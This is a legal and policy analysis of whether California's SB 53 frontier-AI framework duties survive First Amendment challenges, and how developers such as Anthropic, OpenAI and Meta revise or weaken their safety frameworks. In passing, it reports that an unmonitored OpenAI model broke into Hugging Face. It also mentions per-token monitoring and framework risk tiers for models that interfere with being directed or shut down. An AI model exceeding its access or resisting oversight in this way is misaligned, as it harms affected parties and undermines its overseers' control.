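The ruling left most of the program in place. The manufacturers did not object on free speech grounds to investigating their suppliers or reporting what they found, and those duties survived. They had suggested, as a less intrusive alternative, that companies describe their products in their own words. This fairly directly supports the move from state certifications to company frameworks. But because of the manufacturers' concession, the judges never had to decide whether the government could force a company to write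 about a subject it would rather avoid.

Requiring a developer to certify that a model is safe enough would raise a similar problem, because the signer and the state may honestly disagree about what counts as an "unreasonable risk." But the danger to such a law is easy to overstate. Company officers routinely certify to regulators that they have followed the law, and hardly anyone thinks that requiring a tax return violates the First Amendment. SB 1047's statement would also have gone to the Attorney General, not on a product label. And although the Washington court read Zauderer as a rule about advertising, the Ninth Circuit has held that it applies more broadly.

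### Writing about subjects that the state chose

SB 53 doesn't prescribe any wording, so a developer that thinks a risk is remote can say so. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief in the training-data case with 28 scholars and civil society groups, made the best version of this argument. A required warning can mislead people even when every word is true, but a company that writes its own disclosure can add whatever context it wants to prevent this. The glyphosate problem therefore mostly disappears, because the company never has to repeat the state's view of the science.

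Even so, in 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked two California laws that let companies use their own words.

The law in X Corp. v. Bonta required social media companies to report to the Attorney General on how they moderated content, including whether and how their terms of service defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. A company could have answered that it defined none of them. The court still applied strict scrutiny and held that the reporting duty probably violated the First Amendment. The judges accepted that a company's existing policies might be commercial speech, but objected that the reports would also reveal its opinions on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics", in categories the state had picked.

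NetChoice v. Bonta concerned online services that children were likely to use. Before launching one, a business had to write a report on how the service might harm children and a plan to reduce those risks. The state could ask to see the report but would not publish it. The court applied strict scrutiny here too, because many of the risks came from children seeing harmful material. A business would have to decide which lawful speech was bad for children and act on that judgment, which made it a kind of censor for the state.

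SB 53 resembles both laws in form. It requires developers to disclose "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks, in the Assembly committee's words, much as the law in X Corp. required disclosures about hate speech. Like the children's law in NetChoice, it makes a company identify dangers and describe what it does to reduce them. The courts ruled against the reporting duty in X Corp. even though companies were free to answer "we don't", and against the one in NetChoice even though the reports were confidential.

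In substance, SB 53 is further from both. The judges in NetChoice objected to a duty to assess the risk of exposure to disfavored speech, but noted that a duty to measure and report other kinds of risk might raise no problem. SB 53 is about deaths, injuries and property damage. A developer explaining how it stops thieves from copying its model weights isn't revealing its views on a political question or deciding what anyone may read.

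The resemblance is strongest for help with weapons. If a chatbot tells a user how to make a pathogen more contagious, the danger comes from information, and the usual safeguard is to make the model refuse. A developer that must describe its policy on such answers must say which knowledge it thinks is too dangerous to share. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk limits this problem, since it excludes information available elsewhere and covers only very large harms. Detailed instructions for mass murder are also much less sympathetic speech than the material at issue in NetChoice. A court could easily distinguish the cases if it wanted to, but the objection isn't frivolous.

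### The climate ruling

On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit decided a case about a law that looks even more like SB 53. California's SB 261 required companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same threshold as SB 53's, to publish a report every two years on the financial risks that climate change posed to them. According to Mondaq, the report also had to describe steps to mitigate those risks. The state chose the subject, and each company wrote the report and posted it on its own website.

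The court held that all of SB 261 probably violated the First Amendment. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the judges objected mainly to two requirements for the reports' content. Companies would have to predict such things as future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations. They would also have to say how climate change should influence their business plans, which is a question of values as well as fact. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), also a law firm's summary, the court said the law made companies answer "a speculative and contested policy question".

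The same decision was more favorable to SB 253, which requires larger companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions. The court allowed California to require reporting of emissions from a company's own operations and from the energy it buys. It classed these figures as commercial speech because they are facts about a company's operations that investors might use, and compared them to "product warnings in capital markets". But it applied strict scrutiny to the requirement to report emissions from suppliers, customers and other third parties, and found that requirement probably unconstitutional as well. Companies would have had to collect data held by others or rely on estimates, and the court thought such figures were too remote from investors' decisions.

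SB 53 requires all of these types of information. A developer that reports its model's score on a biology test is stating a fact about its own product, much as a factory does when it reports its emissions. When the developer estimates how likely a terrorist is to succeed with the model's help, the answer depends on people it doesn't know. When it explains how much risk it is willing to accept, it is making a value judgment.

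California could reasonably reply that SB 261 concerns how outside events might hurt a company's finances, whereas SB 53 concerns how a company's own product might hurt other people. That makes SB 53 much closer to an ordinary safety warning, and the Supreme Court said in NIFLA that it was not questioning health and safety warnings long considered permissible. California could also argue that climate policy is more politically divisive than preventing biological attacks. This argument is weaker because people disagree about the more extreme AI risks, and in the glyphosate case scientific disagreement was enough to make a warning controversial.

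The court's discussion of alternatives is awkward for supporters of light regulation, because it suggests that a lighter law can be more vulnerable to a compelled speech challenge than a stricter rule about conduct, which might compel no speech. Applying strict scrutiny, the judges asked whether California could have reduced emissions without compelling speech, and one answer was to regulate emissions directly. By the same logic, California could tell AI developers what safety measures to take instead of making them write about safety. Legislators rejected that approach when they replaced SB 1047 with SB 53.

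The decision is not final. The judges were ruling on a request to block the laws temporarily, so they decided only which claims would probably succeed. One of the three dissented in part. WilmerHale put the deadline for requesting a rehearing at around November 23 and noted that Supreme Court review was possible.

### xAI v. Bonta

The most closely watched case about AI disclosure concerns a different California law, AB 2013, which has applied since January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from, how much there is, whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information, how the developer cleaned it, and whether any of it is synthetic, meaning artificially generated.

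xAI, which now goes by SpaceXAI, sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. It published a limited summary the next day and argued that the state might demand more. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop California from enforcing the law against it while the case continued.

xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argued for strict scrutiny on two grounds. The law made xAI talk about specific subjects, which the company said was enough by itself. It also exempted models used only for security, aviation or national defense, which xAI called a way of favoring some viewpoints over others. The motion cited a legislative analysis that spoke of finding biased data, and argued that California was trying to influence what Grok says by exposing what it learned from. Even under a gentler test,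 xAI argued, the law would fail because consumers care about how a model performs and only competitors would study its ingredients.

Judge Jesus Bernal denied the motion on March 4, 2026. *PPC Land*, a marketing news site, reported that he started from a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision about drug prices, Pharmaceutical Research & Manufacturers v. Stolfi. He read it to mean that a duty to address the public directly gets strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a long extract from the order on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, shows that he considered the summaries commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models and so inform an actual or potential transaction. A doctor, for example, might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. Bernal found nothing in the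 statute suggesting that California wanted to control models' output, and noted that the phrase about biased data came from a labor group that supported the bill.

Bernal then had to choose between two tests for commercial speech, Zauderer and the more demanding Central Hudson. He was inclined to see the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, as Zauderer requires, but he applied Central Hudson because the Supreme Court has rarely used Zauderer outside misleading advertising. He could not yet tell whether California was asking for more than it needed. He concluded that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning, but not the likelihood required for an injunction.

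xAI lost its other claims at this stage too. It argued that the state was taking its trade secrets without paying for them, but Bernal found its description of those secrets too general. That argument would be hard to reuse against SB 53, which lets a developer redact trade secrets from its framework.

xAI did win on one procedural point, according to PPC Land (2026). California argued that the company had no right to sue because nobody had tried to enforce the law against it. Bernal disagreed, since xAI had disclosed only part of what the law might require and the state would not promise to leave it alone. A developer that published a deliberately thin framework could probably challenge SB 53 in the same way, without waiting for a fine.

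On appeal to the Ninth Circuit, xAI called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). California and its allies asked for a more lenient approach than Bernal's. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology urged the court to apply Zauderer and compared the summaries to ingredient labels. The Knight Institute also argued for relaxed review when a law helps accurate information about commercial products reach the public.

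The judges heard oral argument on November 18, 2026. One of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The court had not published a decision as of November 28. The law remains in force, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case until the appeal is over.

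The climate ruling came nine days before the argument, and it binds the judges in xAI's case unless a larger panel or the Supreme Court overturns it. On balance, it probably helps California defend AB 2013, because a summary of training data mostly describes what a company has already done, like a report of its own emissions. The ruling would be much less favorable to California in a case about SB 53, so a victory over xAI would not show that required frameworks are safe from a compelled-speech challenge.

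The breadth of the decision matters more than who wins. If the judges hold that only advertising and similar speech counts as commercial speech, almost any public disclosure law could face strict scrutiny. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reported in July that such a ruling could affect SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois act. A spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation told the publication that xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low", though his group supports the law. If the judges instead rule against xAI because a list of data sources is purely factual, their decision will do little to settle whether a law can require developers to publish predictions of catastrophe.

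Some of xAI's arguments would help California defend SB 53. The company argued that training data was useless to consumers and told the court that reports from developers or outside certifiers who test models are "far more useful". It also complained that AB 2013 does not make developers warn the public about the dangers of their products. SB 53 requires large developers to report their assessments of catastrophic risk, which is much closer to what xAI said consumers need. California's lawyers would surely quote these remarks, although a court would not hold the company to them in a different case.

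The speech claim in xAI's Colorado suit is more relevant to SB 53, because it challenges the kind of forced prediction that troubled the Ninth Circuit in the climate case. But Colorado is in a different federal circuit, so a decision there would not bind California's judges.

### How a framework might fare

A court would probably treat some of SB 53's requirements differently from others. The table sorts the main kinds of required information by their closest precedent. The last column is a prediction, since no court has ruled on any of these requirements.

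| What the developer must disclose | Closest precedent | Likely level of scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| A model's release date, languages and intended uses | Training-data summaries | Intermediate, or the Zauderer test |
| Results of tests it has already run | A company's own emissions | Intermediate |
| Existing security measures and release procedures | Existing moderation policies in X Corp. | Probably intermediate |
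| How it judges the chance of a catastrophe and how much protection is enough | Climate risk reports | Possibly strict |
| Risks from models that it uses only in-house | Climate risk reports | Possibly strict |

Disclosures about internal use are difficult to classify as commercial speech. Bernal called the training-data summaries commercial because they help people choose a product, but customers can't choose a model that a company never releases. California would need to argue that the information matters to investors, who could lose a great deal if an internal model caused a disaster. Under the climate decision, investors' needs can make speech commercial, but only for facts closely linked to their investment decisions.

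If a court applied intermediate scrutiny, SB 53 would probably survive. Preventing mass deaths is clearly a substantial interest, and the law lets companies redact sensitive details. But California might struggle to prove that publishing frameworks makes anyone safer. In the climate case, it could point to studies showing that requiring companies to report their own emissions cut those emissions by about 7 to 8 percent. But SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and catastrophes are too rare for the state to measure a similar drop. The state could more plausibly measure intermediate effects, such as whether companies run more safety tests.

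California's law would be much more likely to fail under strict scrutiny. The state's interest would still be compelling, but xAI and others would propose ways to pursue it with less public speech. They could repeat xAI's Colorado arguments about state testing and voluntary publication. They could also suggest that California require particular safeguards or collect frameworks confidentially, as it already does with summaries of risk from internal use. California would answer that it lacks the expertise to write those safeguards and that voluntary reports have been inconsistent. These answers are reasonable, but the Ninth Circuit was not persuaded when the state argued for mandating climate reports rather than encouraging voluntary ones.

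The state's position would also depend on how it interpreted the law. If the Attorney General accepted frameworks that described a company's actual procedures and left out its opinions about catastrophe, the duty would look more like disclosure of existing policies. A company sued for dismissing a risk too casually could object that the state was punishing an opinion. Demanding a fuller explanation might therefore reduce vagueness by making a framework clearer, but make the speech problem worse.

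### Following what the company published

Once a developer has a framework, SB 53 requires the developer to follow it. This duty mostly regulates conduct. If a company skipped a promised test, the state would fine it for skipping the test, whatever its opinions. California could require the same test directly without compelling any speech.

Cohen v. Cowles Media (1991) is the case that best supports enforcing a company's own words. During Minnesota's 1982 election, campaign adviser Dan Cohen gave two newspapers court records about a rival candidate after reporters promised not to name him as the source. Editors at both papers overruled the reporters and printed his name, and he lost his job. When he sued, the newspapers argued that the First Amendment protected their right to publish true information.

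The Supreme Court ruled against the newspapers by five votes to four. Minnesota's law on broken promises applied to everyone, not just the press. The newspapers, rather than the state, had limited what they could print by making the promise, so the Court described any restriction on publishing as "self-imposed". On this reasoning, a developer that chose the terms of its framework can hardly claim that the state censors it by enforcing them.

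The obvious reply is that the newspapers could have refused to promise Cohen anything, whereas SB 53 requires a large developer to write a framework and then fines the developer for breaking it. The Act also targets a handful of AI companies, while Minnesota's law applied generally. And Cohen relied on a promise made to him and was harmed when it was broken, but the state can fine a developer even if nobody relied on the framework or was harmed.

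These differences weaken the comparison but have little effect on the duty itself. California doesn't need Cohen to enforce a promise to run tests or guard a building, because it can regulate such conduct anyway. Cohen matters more when a framework limits what a model will say. Suppose a developer promises that its chatbot will refuse questions about culturing dangerous viruses, and later decides that the refusals are too broad. If California fined it for relaxing them without following its framework, the developer could argue that the state was controlling the chatbot's speech. California would reply that the developer chose the restriction and that the Act didn't require this particular one.

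A subtler objection is that the threat of a fine might lead executives to leave a sincere aspiration out of the framework, which resembles the chilling effect that courts worry about in free speech cases. But contract and advertising law have the same effect, and a company can usually avoid it by saying clearly which statements are commitments and which are hopes.

A legislature could almost entirely avoid this reply by binding only companies that chose to publish a framework. The law would then be much closer to Cohen, since a company could avoid liability by staying silent. But that would give companies a reason to stay silent, which SB 53 was meant to prevent. The requirement to publish raises the most serious speech problem, but it also stops developers from escaping the rest of the law.

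### If the duty to publish fell

Under SB 53's severability clause, if a court strikes down one provision, the rest of the Act stays in force as far as it can work without that provision. California's courts treat such a clause as strong evidence of what the Legislature wanted, but they still ask whether the invalid words can be removed while leaving the remaining text coherent, whether the remainder can operate by itself, and whether legislators would have passed it alone. A federal court would apply the same state rules.

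The easiest case is a ruling that California cannot make companies publish their frameworks. A judge could remove "publish" from section 22757.12(a) and still require developers to write, carry out and comply with a framework. The Attorney General could still obtain the document in an investigation and sue over a violation. Outsiders could no longer compare what a company promised with what it did, so enforcement would depend much more on employees who came forward. The judge would presumably also strike down the duty to publish and justify a material modification, for the same reason.

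Legislators might not have wanted this version, because their main declared purpose was transparency and a secret framework provides little. But the severability clause would push a court toward saving the duty, and a secret framework would still serve the Act's other aim of making developers manage catastrophic risks.

A broader ruling would be harder to confine to one part of the Act. In NetChoice, the court objected to making businesses write reports even though the reports were not public. If a judge applied that reasoning to SB 53, the duty to write a framework would be invalid too. The duty to comply would then apply to nothing, except perhaps a framework that a company had published voluntarily. Keeping the duty for that purpose might look more like rewriting the Act than removing part of it.

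Several other provisions do not depend on the framework and would probably survive either ruling:

- the duty to report critical safety incidents to the state
- protection for whistleblowers
- the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk
- the basic facts about each new model in a transparency report.

Incident reports are the safest of these disclosures from a compelled-speech challenge. They mostly describe events that have already happened, and they go to a government agency instead of the public. The ban on false statements applies only when a company speaks, whether by choice or because it has to, so it would cover fewer statements if companies no longer had to publish frameworks. The risk assessments in a transparency report are more open to challenge than the basic facts, because the same objections could be raised against them as against the framework.

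The climate case shows that a severability ruling can also threaten the valid parts of a law. The Ninth Circuit blocked the rule on suppliers' and customers' emissions but asked the lower court to decide whether California could enforce the rest of SB 253 without it. WilmerHale warned that if the state could not, companies' duty to report their own emissions could be blocked too, even though the Ninth Circuit thought that duty was probably constitutional.

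### No direct challenge so far

No company appears to have sued to block SB 53, RAISE or the Illinois act on free speech grounds. Transformer mentioned the three only as laws that a broad ruling for xAI might endanger. The lack of suits against the New York and Illinois laws is unsurprising, since their framework duties do not begin until 2027 and 2028. A challenge to either law would go to a different federal appeals court, which would not have to follow the Ninth Circuit.

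SB 53 has been in force since January, and xAI, which sued over the training-data law, AB 2013, on December 29, 2025, would be the obvious challenger. Instead, its motion in that case cites the *xAI Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, dated the day after it sued. A company can publish a framework and still believe that the state has no right to demand it, as xAI did with its training-data summary. But SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and describe their own practices, so they have less reason to spend money and risk goodwill fighting it.

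The first real test may therefore come from a company defending itself. If the Attorney General tried to fine a developer for publishing an inadequate framework, the developer would have good reason to raise the First Amendment, even if it had previously praised the law. Its argument would be stronger there than in a case about a skipped safety test, where the state could show that the developer hadn't done something it had promised to do.

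## How far a developer can revise or weaken its framework

SB 53 lets a large developer strengthen or weaken its framework at any time. Under subdivision (b) of California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material modification, it must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days.

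A developer has 30 days after changing its framework to tell the public about the change. It doesn't need approval or have to warn anyone beforehand, whereas companies in some older regulated fields need an official's consent before they relax a safety plan. The Act doesn't specify what the developer's justification must contain, so "our main competitor stopped running this test" would apparently be enough. The developer also doesn't have to keep the old version online or mark what it changed, so a reader who didn't save a copy may have to rely on the company's own account of the difference.

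Two other provisions limit this freedom a little. The sixth subject that a framework must cover is how the developer approaches "revisiting and updating" it, "including any criteria that trigger updates". The developer must also comply with its own framework, including whatever it says about revisions. If a framework requires the board to approve every change after hearing from the safety staff, an executive who edits a threshold alone would put the company in breach, even if the new threshold was sensible.

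This limit is only as strong as the company's own wording. The word "any" suggests that a developer may have no criteria for updating its framework at all. A criterion that triggers an update requires the company to reconsider its framework at certain times, but doesn't prevent it from making changes at other times. A company could also use its revision procedure to loosen that same procedure, and then change the threshold.

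Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a stricter procedure for revisions than the Act requires. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences. If a developer's legally binding framework included this publication rule, the developer could not lawfully weaken a safeguard and wait a month to disclose it. But Anthropic's policy is voluntary, so the state probably can't enforce it.

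The other limit is the ban on false or misleading statements, which covers the company's justification for a revision. If a company wrote that new research had shown its old test to be too cautious, but its emails showed that it wanted to meet a launch date, the justification could be a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. SB 53 lets a company give a bad reason for weakening its framework, as long as the reason is true.

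### Four weeks in March

Imagine a developer whose framework says, "If a model scores above 60 percent on our virology test, we will not release it until outside experts have checked its safeguards." In 2027, the following happens:

- On March 2, a new model scores 68 percent.
- On March 3, the company raises the threshold to 75 percent.
- On March 4, it releases the model without the outside check.
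- On March 31, it publishes the new framework and a justification.

The company published the change 28 days after making it, two days before the deadline. Whether the release was lawful depends on which version bound the company on March 4.

The company would rely on subdivision (b), which requires a developer that "makes" a modification to publish it within 30 days. This wording suggests that the change takes effect before the public learns of it. If the old threshold stayed in force until publication, allowing 30 days would serve little purpose.

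The Attorney General would rely on subdivision (a), which requires the developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a single framework. On this reading, the company has to follow the framework it has published, and an unpublished edit is only a draft. The Act's aim of transparency supports this reading, because otherwise a company caught breaking a promise could say it had changed the promise the week before, and the only proof might be a dated email.

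The wording slightly favors the company and the purpose favors the state, so a court could go either way. The state would have a stronger case over what the company said in the meantime. The company had to publish its transparency report on the model by March 4. To report honestly, it would have to disclose a score of 68 percent while its website still gave a limit of 60 percent, unless it had grounds to redact the numbers. If it wrote only that the model was "within our thresholds", it would mislead anyone who checked the website. Executives who had changed the number the day before would struggle to show that they had acted reasonably and in good faith.

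A company could avoid the dispute over versions by changing its framework openly. It could post the new threshold on March 3 with a one-paragraph justification and release the model on March 4. Unless its own rules on updates prevented this, it would have complied with its framework. The dispute therefore affects how secretly a company can weaken its standard, but has little effect on how far it can weaken it.

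### The Astra release

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had "Critical" cybersecurity capability, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. On August 18, it said that it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first announcement.

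That was 27 days after the first announcement. A company that changed its rules on the first day of such a period could release the model before it had to tell anyone about the change. OpenAI was much more open. Before the release, it announced its concerns about Astra and its plan to rewrite the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also paused about two weeks of training and put its largest planned run on hold.

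OpenAI had less need to change its rules because the rule for Critical models was unfinished. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted in 2025 that the responses to Critical thresholds were "not yet specified". The company could therefore decide what would be enough after it knew what the model could do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, said that the company had "significantly strengthened" its protections against harmful cyber actions. Those protections may well have been adequate, but OpenAI had not set a standard in advance that outsiders could compare them with.

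OpenAI's reason for the rewrite was that the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fit the systems it was building. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the decision to models approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. Wanting to revise it is understandable, since anyone writing about such models in 2023 had to guess what they would be like. But a threshold is meant to settle in advance what a company will do when a model reaches it. If the company concludes that its rules are out of date because a model has reached the threshold, the threshold has much less value as a promise.

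The rewrite did not necessarily mean weaker safety. OpenAI introduced monitoring that checks every token, or small piece of text, that a model processes, and made it mandatory for its most capable training runs. The monitoring requires roughly 20 percent more computing. The model that broke into Hugging Face in July had not been monitored this way. OpenAI's chief scientist said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. A company's safety practice can therefore improve while its written rules are changing, and SB 53 lets outsiders see more of the rules than of the practice.

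### Weakening a standard without editing it

A developer can often lower its standard without making a modification it would have to publish, most easily by using loose wording from the start. A company that promised to pause development "as appropriate" never has to amend that promise. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) gives a similar example from Meta, which commits to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels" but decides for itself what is acceptable. Meta could therefore come to tolerate more risk without changing the sentence.

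Some companies also make their promises depend on what competitors do. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, traced how such a clause broadened in Anthropic's policy. The 2023 version had a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic said it would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

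OpenAI included a comparable clause in its April 2025 framework. It can reduce its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

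These clauses have a sensible rationale, since one company's refusal to provide dangerous help prevents less harm if anyone can already get that help from a rival's model. But the clauses can also let several companies weaken their safeguards together. Suppose two developers each promise to be slightly safer than their least careful competitor. If that competitor cuts its safeguards, both can cut theirs almost as far without breaking their promises. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measured risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could lead to a collective weakening of standards.

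A developer that uses such a clause is following its framework, so it probably doesn't have to give the public a justification under subdivision (b). It has to do only what the clause requires. OpenAI's promise to announce any reduction is valuable because, without it, SB 53 might not make the company disclose one.

A company can also describe a change as a clarification, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. If a court agreed, the company would not have to justify the change.

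A developer could also weaken its framework through a series of small edits. Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and four more versions by July 8, according to the list on its website. The company links to a marked-up comparison for each of the four, which is good practice. But a developer that revised a legally binding framework that often could argue that each edit was too small to be material, even if the edits together made a large difference. SB 53 doesn't say whether to judge them separately or together.

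Finally, a company can put its more ambitious promises in a separate voluntary policy, as Anthropic did. When it announced its compliance framework in December 2025, Anthropic wrote that the law ensured developers' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". Two months later, it openly dropped its best-known commitment, which was in the voluntary policy. Unless the compliance framework contained the same promise, SB 53 did not require Anthropic to explain the change, though it did explain it at length.

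### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's revision is the best documented of those made in 2026. The table draws mainly on a comparison by Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance at the research organization GovAI.

| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or release of models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable | No general promise to pause, and a promise to delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
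| Protecting model weights from hostile states | A requirement at a higher capability level | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | A written case that the risks were acceptable, once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | A recommendation that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, at a higher level of capability |
| Safeguards for future models | Set for two levels ahead | Set for the next level only |
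| Current protections against chemical and biological misuse | Already in place | A promise to maintain or improve them, whatever competitors do |
| Public reporting | Safety reports on new models | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months, and a public list of safety goals |

The most important change is to the promise about pausing. Anthropic now promises to delay development or release as needed in two situations, both involving extremely capable models. The first is when it has a clear lead over everyone else. The second is when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, in which case it will at least match them. The promise doesn't cover a close race in which one or two competitors are careless. A promise to pause would probably be hardest to keep in that situation, which is also when the public might most want somebody to slow down.

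Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the new policy. One was that the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available before such studies ended.

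Anthropic also said that the political climate had turned against regulation and that one company might be unable to meet some of the higher requirements alone. It cited a report by the research institute RAND, which described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. The policy itself also argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

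The old policy left most of the higher safety levels undefined. Anthropic also said that it could have defined them in a way that made compliance easy, but rejected this option because it would undermine the policy's spirit. This is to its credit, because outsiders would have found such a change much harder to notice. Adding a missing definition looks like progress even when the definition is weak.

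Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous. A commenter on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had never described the policy as depending on what other companies did, and called the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive".

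Williams and Freund agreed that Anthropic had given the impression of a binding promise and had failed to correct it. But they considered the loss smaller than it seemed, because the exception for competitors had always been in a footnote. They also doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. They first disliked the new policy but came to see it more favorably because the new reports cover models used only inside the company and explain why it decided to proceed. On balance, they thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it won't follow.

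They are probably right about honesty, but their argument also shows how weak the earlier promise was. Readers had treated it as firm for more than two years, but a footnote allowed the company to escape it, and a court enforcing a framework under SB 53 would take that footnote into account.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had four risk levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. The April 2025 version kept only High and Critical. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a review on the forum LessWrong, conceded that the lower levels triggered nothing, since every capable model would reach Medium, but the reviewer thought they had helped people compare models on a common scale. The review summarized the original Critical level as an instruction to stop training and ideally return to an earlier version of the model. The 2025 version allows development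 to continue at that level once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and put them in place.

OpenAI said the 2025 revision added detail on how it would design safeguards and check that they worked, and called the framework "a living document". An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders make the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. They are also responsible for the company's commercial success.

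The Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI added in May 2026 is broader in some respects, because its risk tiers also cover harmful manipulation and loss of control.

Google DeepMind's revisions have also broadened its framework. In September 2025, the company added harmful manipulation to the dangers it tracks. Singhal noted that the framework also covers misaligned models that might interfere with people's ability to direct them or shut them down.

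Meta's 2025 framework based its thresholds on whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe. The word "uniquely" has much the same effect as a clause about competitors. If another company released a model that gave the same dangerous help, Meta's model might no longer be unique, and the threshold would become harder to reach even though Meta had edited nothing. Singhal objects more broadly that developers set the thresholds for their own models, so a company can satisfy its framework "to the letter" while the whole system remains unsafe.

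The companies expanded their frameworks to cover new dangers and include more reporting and, in OpenAI's case, more monitoring. But they also loosened some promises, mostly those that would have stopped them from building or releasing a model. Those promises are the most expensive to keep, so this is roughly what one would expect from companies in a race.

### How good were the frameworks to begin with?

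According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored companies' safety frameworks and supported each score with quotations and suggestions for improvement.

The totals were low, with Cohere's the lowest at 8 percent. Combining the best existing practice on each criterion produced much higher results, shown in the last column below.

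| Part of the framework | Median score | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is largest for governance, which includes audits, board oversight and clear responsibility for decisions. Companies could copy much of this from banks or airlines without solving any new scientific problem. Yet the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audits. Such executives and audits might stop a chief executive from relaxing a threshold before a launch.

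Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had become weaker or less specific "without clear justification". They wrote that outsiders can't easily tell a legitimate adaptation from a retreat without a list of changes and the reasons for them. SB 53 now requires developers to justify material changes, which should help. This requirement would help more if developers stated how much risk they were willing to accept, because readers could then see when that amount increased. According to Ziosi and colleagues, one of the choices California faces as it implements the law is how detailed frameworks should be.

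The scores measure only whether a commitment appears in a document, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it. Two careful reviewers could also score the same paragraph differently. And the frameworks keep changing, so Anthropic's top score of 34 percent applies to the policy it replaced in February 2026. Dropping the promise to pause would presumably lower that score, while the new provisions for outside review might raise it.

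### Would stricter rules make companies promise less?

Developers have a good reason to resist tighter limits on revision. If a company could never withdraw a promise, its lawyers would advise it to promise very little. A company that can correct its mistakes can risk writing down an ambitious plan and seeing whether it works.

A rough calculation shows how strong this incentive is under SB 53. For each promise, a company might expect a cost of about

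q × (F + R),

where q is the chance that it breaks the promise and gets caught, F is the fine, and R is the cost of the lawsuit and the bad publicity. If q is 10 percent and F is the maximum of $1 million, the fine contributes $100,000 to the expected cost. That is 0.02 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that the framework duty covers. A fine this small shouldn't frighten a company out of making a useful promise, though it also won't do much to make the company keep it. R could be far larger, but much of the bad publicity would follow a broken voluntary promise too.

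Companies may still be more cautious than this suggests, because a legal violation could damage their relations with regulators and investors and help someone suing over an accident. Anthropic kept its more ambitious policy outside its compliance framework, which is consistent with such caution, although the company also wanted to keep the policy focused on the most extreme risks.

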